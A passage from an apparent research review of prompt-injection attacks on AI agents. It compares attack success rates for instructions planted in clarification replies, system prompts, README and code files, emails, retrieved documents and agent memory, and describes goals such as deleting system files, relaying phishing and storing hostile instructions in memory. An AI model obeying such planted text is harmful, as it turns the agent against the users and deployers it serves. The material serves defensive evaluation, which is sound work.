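| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | +12.0 | +12.0 | −8.6 |
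| o3 | −1.2 | +32.5 | +31.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +2.3 | +20.6 | +22.9 | +6.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +5.0 | +28.3 | +33.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | −7.8 | +26.6 | +18.8 | +24.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +27.7 | +25.2 | +25.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −16.1 | +26.3 | +10.2 | +11.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −4.6 | +50.9 | +46.3 | +3.6 |

Asking for clarification explains only a small part of the increase in risk that Sehwag and colleagues report, although they present their main finding as a danger of asking. Asking made tool outputs clearly more dangerous only for the two Gemini models.

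The remainder is not purely a channel effect, because the attack text changes along with the channel. In the reply condition, GPT-4o-mini sees the agent's question, answers it correctly and works the attacker's goal into the answer as though it were part of the task. Text planted in a tool's output contains no such answer. Sehwag and colleagues say that they held the attack's content fixed, but they fixed only the goal and let the wording vary. AgentDojo's early results showed how much wording can matter. Sakib and colleagues avoided this problem by using byte-identical text, which would be hard here because a reply has to fit the question. A reply also always reaches the model, whereas the agent may never call the tool that returns the planted text.

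The two kinds of reply are more closely matched in wording. Both answer the question and carry the attacker's goal, and both come at the same moment, but one is labelled as a tool's output and the other as a user message. GPT-5.4 obeyed 12.0% of the replies labelled as tool output and 59.2% of those labelled as user messages. The rates were 24.3% and 82.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, and again almost equal for DeepSeek V3.2, at 77.3% and 78.2%. The label therefore seems to have a large effect on some models, although the texts may not have been identical. This is relevant to developers because an agent that asks its questions in ordinary conversation, without a special tool, receives the answer as a user message.

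### Models that moved the other way

After asking for clarification, three models became clearly less likely to obey instructions in ordinary tool outputs: DeepSeek V3.2 by 16.1 points, Qwen3-235B by 7.8 and Kimi K2.5 by 4.6. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that these models trust incoming text less once they have asked for help. The models may also have just got less done, since an agent that gives up early reads fewer tool outputs and has fewer chances to follow the instructions in them. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 80.1% of its tasks with a full request and no attack, but only 59.1% after asking for clarification.

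When the attack moved from the user's original request to the clarification reply, a different group of models became safer, namely Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The two Qwen models and DeepSeek V3.2 became much more vulnerable. An extra task may stand out more in the answer to a narrow question than at the end of a long request, and the stronger models may be better at noticing it. However, the wording changed here too, since the attacker's goal was added to the end of the original request but worked into the text of the reply.

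The paper describes Claude Opus 4.7 inconsistently. One passage calls it robust both before and after a question, while another lists it among models that withstand attacks in tool outputs but get worse during clarification. The published rates support the first description. The model obeyed 2.1% of attacks in tool outputs before a question, 2.6% of those in tool outputs after one, and 2.2% of those in replies. On matched scenarios, attacks in replies succeeded 0.9 percentage points less often than attacks in tool outputs before a question.

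Chance could easily explain even that small improvement. The published figures imply that the outcome changed in only four of the 463 matched scenarios, each time in the model's favour. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. All of the model's failures through tool outputs and replies occurred in the travel suite, where 16.0% of attacks in tool outputs before a question succeeded.

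### What an attacker needs in order to use a reply

Sehwag and colleagues describe three ways for hostile text to get into a clarification reply. The user might look up the answer in a document that an attacker has altered and pass on the hostile text. The agent might ask its question in a shared Slack or Teams channel, where other people can answer. Or software that assembles the reply, such as a web form or a retrieval system, might add text from an untrusted source.

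The second and third are straightforward, but the first requires a user who is answering a question about a yoga class to paste in an instruction such as "email these strangers" without noticing it. ASPI doesn't measure how often any of this happens, since the experiment delivers every poisoned reply to the agent by design. The attacker in the experiment also knows more than the one in the stated threat model, who doesn't know the user's task. GPT-4o-mini wrote the poisoned replies with access to the full task and the agent's question. That access is realistic for a stranger reading a shared channel, but not for someone who edited a document a week earlier.

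Other limits could push the rates up or down. Each task lacks one detail and allows one round of questions. Sehwag and colleagues think this makes their rates underestimates, because longer exchanges would give attackers more openings. They also didn't test an adaptive attacker, who could presumably do better. An unrelated task may or may not be easier to spot when attached to a short factual answer than in a long discussion. The researchers tried two simple defences, which lowered the rates for replies but didn't bring them close to zero.

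### System prompts

An attacker who can write to the system prompt has less need to trick the model, because the model treats that text as the developer's rules. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes such attacks as persistent and notes that existing studies focus mainly on threats from user prompts and model output.

To poison a system prompt, an attacker has to be able to change the prompt itself, not just send the application a message or plant a web page. This is a much stronger requirement than in most work on prompt injection, and someone who meets it may be able to do other damage as well. But a poisoned system prompt is more persistent than a poisoned email, because the application sends it to the model in every conversation with every user, while the email affects only the sessions in which an agent reads it.

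Outsiders have one plausible way to tamper with system prompts, which is to publish poisoned ones on public marketplaces. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use system prompts downloaded from these marketplaces, and treats this as a weakness in the software supply chain. It studies conditional poisoning, in which the prompt is meant to make the model misbehave only in certain circumstances. A developer who tested such a prompt on a few ordinary questions would probably find nothing wrong.

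The system prompt is close to safe as a channel when an application writes its own and controls who can edit it, however readily the model follows instructions there. The exception is text that people don't think of as part of the system prompt, such as the tool descriptions that Anthropic's interface inserts into it.

### Whether models rank instructions as intended

The system prompt is also supposed to protect the application, because the model is meant to follow it over any user message or tool output that contradicts it. Researchers test this by putting incompatible instructions in two channels and checking which one the model follows.

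Counting how often a model follows the system prompt over the user message can mislead, because the model may tend to follow one of the instructions wherever it appears. For example, a model that usually gives short answers will appear to defer to a system prompt that asks for brevity. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests 41 conflicts over matters such as language, formatting and tone, and corrects for this tendency by also giving each model both instructions in the user message. It then measures how much more often the model follows an instruction when that instruction moves to the system prompt. A score of zero means that the system prompt adds no authority.

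Only three of the eight models tested gave the system prompt extra weight: Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19). Two Llama models (−0.29 and −0.26) and Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15) gave it less weight, and the channel made no clear difference for the other two. When the user's message imitated a jailbreak, the Llama models almost stopped following the system prompt. A developer using one of them can't assume that a rule will carry more weight because it is in the system prompt. None of the models named here is among the most capable, so the result may not hold for leading commercial models.

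*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested a wider range of models, with 32 configurations. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, and the user's request over a conflicting tool output 69.6% of the time. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other (correlation 0.83), but there were exceptions. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores against users (92.7% and 93.1%), but against tools Grok scored 61.2% and Claude scored 100%.

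The two halves of the benchmark test partly different requirements, so the gap between their scores doesn't establish that tool outputs are the weaker point. Keeping to permitted topics, where models score 93.8%, is tested only in the half with conflicting users, while sticking to the user's task, where they score 66.6%, is tested only in the half with conflicting tools. Averaging only the five categories that both halves share narrows the gap from 15.0 points to about 12.5, and even within those categories the tests differ.

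The average for tools also includes many harmless failures. Models resisted only 49.8% of injected instructions about format, such as changing the language of the answer, but 80.3% of those that tried to make them disclose information. McCauley and colleagues also found that the effect of a system prompt warning about untrusted tool outputs varied widely between models. A detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started from almost the same score, reached only 35.2%.

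Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, got the opposite order. They tested 13 models in six languages and divided each model's score under a conflict by its score without one:

compliance = score with the conflicting instruction / score without it

Average compliance was 45.2% when a user contradicted the system prompt, 56.1% when a tool output contradicted the system prompt, and 60.9% when a tool output contradicted the user. Models followed the system prompt least when the user contradicted it, whereas McCauley and colleagues found that models upheld the system prompt better than they upheld the user's request against tools. Language doesn't explain the disagreement, because conflicts between the system prompt and the user also had the lowest compliance when everything was in English (45.9%, against about 55% for the other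 two).

The choice of models and tasks is a likelier reason. Moon and colleagues included several small open models, and their conflicts involve tasks such as translating a passage versus answering questions about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both teams tested, scored about 91% in both halves of IH-Benchmark but averaged only about 61% in Moon and colleagues' tests. Because the same model's scores differ by thirty points on two tests of the same ability, a deployer can't use either test to determine which pair of channels is weaker in general. Moon and colleagues' best-controlled comparison is between users and tools that conflict with the system prompt. Its result at least fits the intended ranking, since users overrode the system prompt more often than tools did.

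Training can improve these scores. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's current order of priority as system, developer, user, tool, which now ranks the application developer below the model provider. They trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a program could grade, while a second model kept searching for lower-ranked messages that would defeat it. On separate tests, the share of conflicts it resolved correctly rose from 84% to 95% between system and user and from 83% to 95% between developer and user, but stayed at 86% between system and developer. On an internal set of injections in tool outputs, the score rose from 44% to 100%.

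That perfect score comes from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks from the training dataset, with a bonus for each success. These attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, and fewer than one attempt in 200 worked. That low rate is somewhat reassuring if a deployer expects attackers to try only once, but 11.7% is the better figure to plan around if users can keep trying.

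## Experiments that vary the document or file carrying an instruction

Almost everything an agent fetches for itself, whether a web page, an email, a project's README file or a table of temperatures, reaches the model as tool output, usually behind the same marker. Sakib and colleagues treated tool output as a single place when they moved attack text between it and tool descriptions. But strangers can write to some of these documents far more easily than to others, and a reader would expect instructions in only some of them. An extra step looks ordinary in a README file, which tells people how to install and run a program, but not in a column of temperatures.

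Some applications move a file's contents into a different input channel. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) tested Opencode, a coding assistant that automatically loads a file named AGENTS.md into the model's system context. Anyone who can add that file to a shared project can therefore write something close to a system prompt.

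### One instruction in 36 locations

The most thorough comparison is *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and several universities. They built three test environments, each with ten tasks, from existing collections of agent tasks.

| Test environment | Source of the tasks | Locations for the attack text | Attacker goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2 | 19 files: a README, a TODO list, source code and data files | 7 |
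| Tool use | AgentDojo | 13, including web pages, reviews, emails, calendar entries and shared documents | 12 |
| Workflow | DecodingTrust-Agent | 4: a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira ticket | 5 |

Most of the original tasks were too short for this purpose. For example, an agent that answers a question after checking a calendar once never opens anything else. The team therefore combined two to five programming jobs in each coding task and six to eight requests in each tool-use task. Every coding task also begins by asking the agent to explore the project and skim the relevant files, including any documentation.

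For each attacker goal, they planted the same text at the start, middle or end of one location at a time. Scripts then checked the results to see whether the agent had done its job and whether the attacker had succeeded. They tested eight agents this way, but tested GPT-4o only in the tool-use environment.

An agent can't obey a file it never opens, so the team mostly reported the conditional attack success rate:

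ASR(ℓ) = Pr(attack succeeds | agent read the injected text, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the location, meaning the document and the position within it. The agent counts as having read the text if it appears word for word in the material the agent retrieved. Suppose an agent opens a poisoned file in 40 of 100 runs and obeys the file's instruction in 10 of those 40. The plain attack success rate is 10%, and the rate conditional on reading the instruction is 10/40 = 25%.

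### Documentation, code and data files

The table gives the conditional percentage rates for GPT-5.4 in the coding environment for six of the seven attacker goals. The top two rows are reference points outside the 36 locations, where the team added the text to the end of the user's request or to the description of the tool that runs commands.

| Location | Covert file listing | Insecure database query | Copying a protected file | Discriminatory code | Harmful command shortcut | Deleting a system file |
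|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 66 |
| Tool description | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| README | 86 | 79 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TODO | 61 | 59 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Code files | 19 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Data files | 30 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The seventh goal, fetching a risky web page and following its instructions, never succeeded from any of the four kinds of file. Averaged over all seven goals, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in README and TODO files 2.6 times as often as those in code and data files. The team calls this pattern the "trust region effect", because agents behave as if they trust some parts of their environment more than others. The term describes only behaviour, as the team did not look for trust inside the model.

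Most of that average comes from two goals that resemble ordinary programming work, listing files and writing an insecure query. For discriminatory code, the order reverses, with 10% success through code files and none through the README. The files also differ in more than type. The README and TODO files sit at the top of the project, and the user has just asked the agent to read the documentation, whereas each code or data file belongs to a single job. GPT-5.4 may be more likely to follow instructions in documentation because of the kind of text it is, or because the user pointed the agent to it.

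The high rates for the user's request are unsurprising, and those for the tool description match Sakib and colleagues' results. In their AgentDojo tests, GPT-5.4 obeyed no instructions in tool outputs. Its conditional rate was again close to zero (0.3%) in the new tool-use environment, which reuses AgentDojo's material, but it was 12.2% in the coding environment. A near-zero rate on emails and bank statements is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will treat a code repository.

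### Emails, web pages and messages

In the workflow environment, GPT-5.4 relayed a phishing notice in 23% of runs where it read the text on GitHub, 17% on Slack, 9% on Confluence and 0% on Jira. No other goal succeeded more than 7% of the time on any of the four platforms.

The main tool-use results come from GPT-4o, a much older model that obeyed 43.6% of the instructions it read. Its rates were highest for web pages and reviews, at 55% to 64% depending on the group of attacker goals. It obeyed 37% to 49% of the instructions in calendar entries and 19% to 36% of those in emails. The rate for documents on a cloud drive varied most, from 13% to 50%. These figures show that where an instruction appears among tool outputs can matter, but they don't rank the locations for current models, most of which hardly responded to the text in this environment.

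Weak locations also differ between agents. In the same environment, Gemini-3.1-Pro was more susceptible to instructions in calendar entries and shared documents than to those in web pages and reviews, which worked best on GPT-4o. Weak locations are also hard to guess. When the team asked GPT-5.4 to choose the location most likely to work, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time on tool-use tasks, compared with 53% for a fixed list based on earlier success rates. GPT-5.4 did better than the list at some points in the workflow tests and about as well on coding.

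In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) planted instructions in simulated apps and counted how many previously solved tasks each model then failed. Averaged over 16 models, the failure rate was 3.6% when the injected text was in an email and 24.3% when it was in a text message. However, they planted the injected text in only one place per task, so the tasks and the wording may differ between the two groups. When a real contact asked to change the user's task without the authority to do so, the failure rate was about 46% for both email and text messages.

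Attack success can also vary between parts of a web page. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that, on a mock networking site, nearly all successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick came from the "About" section of a profile. By contrast, *Silent Egress* (2026) found success rates of 97% to 100% in all four page parts it tested. But that experiment used a small Qwen model that followed almost every instruction, so no part could score much higher than another.

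Very resistant models pose the opposite problem, because the one attack text used in *Where You Inject Matters* can hardly reveal which locations are weakest. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed at most 2.6% of the instructions they read in any of the paper's three environments. Gemini-3.1-Pro, by contrast, obeyed 67.0% in coding, 65.3% in workflow and 19.3% in tool use.

### Reading and obeying: the case of Gemini-3.1-Pro

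Gemini-3.1-Pro's results also show why a conditional rate does not measure overall risk. The model often obeyed the instruction in the documentation when it read it, but it opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, even though every coding task began with a request to skim the documentation. It opened code and data files in 77% to 88% of runs.

The attack success rate is the chance that the model reads an instruction multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. Gemini-3.1-Pro reads the README in fewer than 5% of runs, so an attack placed there would rarely succeed even if the model obeyed every instruction it read. It reads code and data files in 77% to 88% of runs. If we use its overall coding rate of 67% as a rough estimate of obedience, attacks through those files succeed in about 52% (0.77 × 0.67) to 59% (0.88 × 0.67) of runs. Someone who looked only at how often the model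 obeys instructions it has read might protect the README first, even though attacks through code and data files are, by this estimate, at least ten times as likely to succeed.

The high rate for documentation is also uncertain because it rests on few cases. Ten tasks, seven goals and three positions make 210 combinations for the README. If the team ran each combination once, Gemini-3.1-Pro read the text at most ten times. Eight successes in ten readings, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

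A conditional rate has another weakness because the agent affects which runs count by choosing which files to open. It may open a README mainly when it is confused, and a confused agent may be easier to mislead. Keeping the instruction's wording fixed may therefore not make locations fully comparable, because the runs that reach one file may differ from those that reach another.

Even so, measuring the two steps separately is much better than not knowing whether the agent read the text. In the tests by Lia and Roy Dipta that combined several hazards, injected text reached the agent in 56.0% of runs. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read it. Stronger models tended to encounter more of the planted text, so a stronger model can face as much risk as a weaker one even if it follows the text it reads less often.

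Day and colleagues used the same split to study how an attack's success depends on how deep the file sits in a project's folders. They tested one model, gpt-oss-120b. Instructions in source code succeeded in 38% of sessions at the second folder level, 24% at the third and 8.5% at the fourth. The model obeyed about 40% of the instructions it read at each of the first three levels, so the drop from the second to the third came mainly from opening fewer of the files. At the fourth level, it opened fewer files and obeyed less often.

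Faults in the test software can be just as misleading. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported attack success rate of 62.8% for a small Llama model and found that undelivered attack texts and faulty scoring were largely responsible for it. With both corrected, the model read the text in 41 of 43 attacks and never obeyed it. If the application uses a search system, an earlier step to measure is whether the search returns the poisoned document.

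### Which tool call carries the text

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied which tool call's output carried the attack. Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 simple office scenarios, each needing up to three tools, and planted the attack text in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call.

| Call carrying the text | Read it | Obeyed, if read | Attack success rate |
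|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Most of this decline occurred because the agent read the text less often. If GPT-4o-mini had been as likely to follow the text after reading it in the second call as in the first, the success rate there would have been 0.35 × 0.67 = 23%, close to the actual 20%. So about 37 of the 40 points lost between the first call and the second came from tasks that finished before the agent reached the text. No scenario required a fourth or fifth call, which explains most of the zeros.

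Rashidi suggests that an agent also becomes harder to divert once it has gathered some harmless context. The falling rates in the third column fit that idea, but two successes in seven readings are too few to establish it. The kind of document also changes with each call. In one scenario, the first call returns a calendar, the second a contact list and the third some notes, so the effect of order is mixed with the effect of location.

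*Where You Inject Matters* uses a control experiment to separate the effect of location from that of reading order. The team rewrote the request for one workflow task so that GPT-5.4 would read its four locations in every possible order. Combining the 24 orders with four locations, five attacker goals and three positions took 1,440 runs. The conditional rate was 6.8% when the agent read the poisoned location first, 3.5% when second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when last. The 95% intervals overlap, and the rates show no steady trend.

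The same runs only modestly support the claim that location matters more. The rate was 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira, and these intervals also overlap. The coding results are much stronger evidence of a location effect, with rates for a single goal ranging from 19% to 86%. Still, both studies are consistent with the view that order matters mainly because it affects what the agent ends up reading.

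*ToolHazard* (2026), which generates its test environments automatically, found that attacks succeeded more often the earlier an agent encountered them. However, its attack success rate counts every run, so the difference may again come partly from runs in which the agent never reached the later attacks.

An instruction can still endanger an agent long after the agent first reads it. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) points out that an agent can copy an instruction into a note early in a task and read the note again just before a sensitive action. Counting steps from the first reading would then understate the danger.

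### Position within a file and length of the task

Text at the end of a document had the highest conditional rate in all three environments of *Where You Inject Matters*. For GPT-4o on tool use, the rates were 39.5% at the start, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. For GPT-5.4 on workflow tasks, they were 2.3%, 3.3% and 5.7%. In coding, the rate at the end was only 0.4 points higher than at the start (13.0% against 12.6%), which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The paper suggests that models give more weight to the text they read most recently. *ToolHazard* similarly found that text in the later fields of a tool's output worked better than text in the earlier ones. Plain prose outputs were also more dangerous than structured formats such as JSON, perhaps because the structure marks where a piece of data ends.

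Other experiments have produced conflicting results about position. Day and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b obeyed 8% of the plain instructions it read at the start of a README, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. When they formatted the text to resemble the markers around the model's own messages, the rates were 6%, 7% and 20%. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that attempts to get false information into agents' memories were most successful when the text was inside a document, especially towards its beginning or middle. The best position for an attack seems to depend on the model, the wording and what the attacker wants, so a filter that checked only the ends of files would be a poor defence.

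The length of the task had a clearer effect. GPT-5.4 obeyed 23.8% of the instructions it read during coding tasks with a single job, 12.2% with two or three jobs and 10.7% with four or five. The groups contain different tasks, so length may not be the whole explanation. Long tasks aren't necessarily safer overall, because each test run contained only one poisoned location. In real use, a longer task usually means opening more files, any of which could be hostile. File length made no clear difference across the 15 files the team examined.

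### Ignored or refused

When an agent reads an attack and doesn't carry it out, it may have recognised the attack and refused, or simply ignored it and continued its task. In the tool-use environment, GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the failed attacks against it and explicitly refused 0.7%. It tried to carry out the other 18.0% but lacked the skill to succeed, so those failures don't show resistance. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of the failed attacks against it, refused 33.2% and attempted none.

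Refusals were even rarer in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger test that hid instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. It ran 19 models through 26,220 attacks without any added defence. About four in five attacks failed, but no model explicitly refused more than 1.0% of the time. Refusals were much more common in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), where 68.4% of 14,560 runs ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the hostile text reached the model but there was no sign that the attack succeeded.

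Ignoring an attack isn't necessarily a worse response. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore conflicting instructions from a lower rank, so silence can mean that such training has worked. But an evaluator can't tell from the result whether the model resisted the instruction or overlooked it. A model that overlooked an instruction because it was badly worded or irrelevant to the task might obey a better one. A trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 where the team's fixed texts had failed. Silence also means that nobody learns of the attack, so the poisoned document stays in place for the next agent to read.

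A low attack success rate is not always evidence that a model resists attacks. In Rashidi's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero, but when the injected text was in the first tool's output, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 scenarios and so never saw the text. It might have resisted in those too, as it did in the other 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, at 3.2%, but they warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. On a separate check based on concrete traces of the attack instead of a language model's judgment, its rate was 11.4%, higher than that of six other models.

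## Stage-by-stage measurement of retrieval and memory

Search systems and memory add further steps to the two already measured for poisoned files, reading and obeying. An assistant that searches a firm's files may add only the five best matches to the context, so a planted document has to outrank genuine ones before the model can read it. A planted memory has to get into storage, come back in a later session and then change what the agent does. The chance of a successful attack is therefore

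- through a retrieved document: P(returned) × P(obeyed, if returned)
- through memory: P(written) × P(recalled, if written) × P(obeyed, if recalled)

An ordinary attack success rate gives only the product of the rates at each stage. A 5% success rate through memory could mean that the software stores few hostile instructions, or that it stores all of them and the model ignores most. A deployer would fix those two systems differently.

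### Whether the search returns the planted document

Most tests of indirect prompt injection don't check whether the system would retrieve the hostile text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) points out that experimenters usually guarantee that the model receives it, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is from the attacker.

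In a typical search system, an embedding model turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, and the system returns the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Chang and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million passages. For every question, they planted one hostile document and checked whether it was among the top five results.

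A document containing only the hostile instruction never reached the top five in any collection. This makes sense because an order to ignore all other sources doesn't resemble an answer to a question about travel expenses. When the researchers prepared the document to rank well for the question, the search returned it almost every time in most collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. Whether the same instruction reaches the model can therefore depend on how the document is prepared, and a test that puts the text straight into the context can't measure that effect.

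The zero and the near certainty are both extreme cases. An attacker could hide an instruction in a realistic travel policy, which would match the question much better than the bare instruction did. Chang and colleagues, though, knew each question in advance and prepared a document for it using the search system's embedding model. Documents prepared with one embedding model sometimes never appeared in searches that used another, and the researchers suspect that an attacker would need to know or guess the right model to succeed.

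The attack's success did not visibly depend on the size of the collection, but it did depend on competition from genuine documents. Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document, which a planted document must beat. In a medical collection where this similarity averaged about 0.64, the planted documents were always retrieved. In the collection of 8.8 million passages, it was as high as 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and averaged 0.75 where it succeeded. These results suggest that questions are most exposed to planted documents when few genuine documents answer them well. A deployer can calculate the similarity without running an attack.

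A model doesn't always follow a document that the search returns. Chang and colleagues passed the search results to a range of open models, and the prepared documents dictated the answer in 10% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Unprepared documents never succeeded, because they never reached the models.

### Two rates for a poisoned memory

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases for memory. In each one, an agent does a job that involves some poisoned material. When the session ends, a language model acting as judge checks whether any entry in the agent's memory now carries the attacker's instruction. A new session then begins with a related request from the user, and the judge checks whether the agent's response follows the instruction. The two rates are

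ASR = N′ / N

RSR = B / N′

where N is the number of test cases, N′ is the number in which the instruction got into memory, and B is the number of those in which it also affected the later response.

The names of these rates are easy to misread. ASR stands for attack success rate, as elsewhere, but here it counts writes to memory, before any harm has occurred. RSR stands for retrieval success rate, but it counts changes in behaviour, so it combines recalling the instruction with obeying it. Since the second rate covers only successful writes, the end-to-end rate is the product:

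ASR × RSR = (N′ / N) × (B / N′) = B / N

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives each agent's two rates and their product, as percentages.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: followed, if written | OpenClaw: product | HERMES: written | HERMES: followed, if written | HERMES: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
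| Order triggered by a common user reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Claim repeated until it seems important | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| False fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Poisoned procedure | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 42.7 |

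HERMES stored the attacker's instruction about twice as often as OpenClaw, but its end-to-end rate was eight times as high. Multiplying the average rates of storing and following the instruction gives 43.1% for HERMES and 6.0% for OpenClaw, nearly the same as averaging the products. OpenClaw's small gap arises because the texts it stored most often were not the ones it followed most often. It stored orders triggered by a user's reply almost four times as often as direct orders, yet the end-to-end rates were 9.4% and 8.1%. Storage rates alone would greatly exaggerate the difference between those two attacks.

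HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the model always receives the instruction, but OpenClaw recalls something only if the model decides to search its memory. OpenClaw's 17.4% could mean that the model rarely searched, or that it searched and ignored what it found, and the benchmark's two rates can't distinguish these cases. The figures also come from one model, and many of the test cases supplied the poisoned material directly, labelled as external data, without requiring the agent to fetch it.

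### Memory systems that store almost everything

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, report much higher write rates. They tested five memory designs with four models, using 16 attacks sent as emails or calendar invitations to an office assistant. The assistant's memory already held a simulated working week. On average, 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% went on to change the agent's behaviour.

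The write rate is 98% mostly because these systems tend to keep every interaction, so an attacker needs to do little to get malicious content stored. The two designs that sometimes failed to store the attack, Mem0 and ExpeL, are the ones that rewrite incoming material before saving it.

Torres and colleagues also measured recall, which averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell as low as 57% in some combinations with the other two models. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 60% covers all the stored attacks or only those the agent recalled. With 94% recall, the end-to-end rate would be 59% (0.98 × 0.60) on the first reading and 55% (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60) on the second. The difference is small here, but it would be large for a system with poor recall.

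The write rate is a poor guide to danger, as one comparison in the study shows. The researchers also sent the assistants a standard attack text from AgentDojo, written to take effect immediately. The assistants stored it about as often as the other attacks, but it affected later sessions in at most 16.7% of cases, partly because the assistants seldom recalled it.

### Where five memory systems differ

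Yang and colleagues measure all three stages separately. They planted one hostile text in the first session of each series of tasks, let the agent work through the rest, and checked every later task. The table shows their results, in per cent, for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, using texts they had not yet tuned to each system.

| Memory system | Written | Recalled in a later task | Followed, if recalled | Followed in a later task |
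|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 |

The recall column covers all later tasks, including those in runs where the text was never written to memory. The last column is therefore the product of the two before it, and multiplying by the write rate as well would count the write step twice.

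Mem0 and Graphiti have almost the same final rate for different reasons. Graphiti stored nearly every text but recalled it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, its memory held the instruction word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left the instruction out. Mem0 often failed to store the text, perhaps because it extracts facts from a session and drops the rest. When Mem0 did store the text, it seems to have recalled it nearly every time, since 56.7 / 60.8 is about 93%, though this figure is rough because the series differ in length.

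GPT-5.6-Luna ignored most of the hostile texts it recalled, but this protection was weaker when the attacker could revise them. Yang and colleagues had another model rewrite the texts using feedback from trial runs. With Letta, almost all of the attacker's gain came from the last stage, where the share of recalled texts that the agent followed rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. Recall rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%.

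The amount already in memory also affects recall. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues first loaded each system with about 50 harmless conversations. Four of the five systems still stored the hostile text more than 95% of the time, but recall was much lower than in the same tasks without the conversations. Letta's recall fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the attack never affected a later task. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect for documents, where genuine material competes with the planted text for a place in the results. A test that starts with an empty memory probably overstates the danger to someone who has used an assistant for months.

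Conditional rates, including those for a late stage, can cover different cases for each model. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark of memory poisoning, counts only the questions on which an agent behaves correctly both without memory and with clean memory. It warns that this gives each model a different set of questions, so the scores are not a direct safety ranking.

### Following a marker through two agents

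Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked attacks through several stages by putting a unique, harmless code in each planted text. Software then looked for the code in every tool call and its result. The last place where the code appeared showed how far the attack had got:

- exposure: the code is in something a tool returned to the agent;
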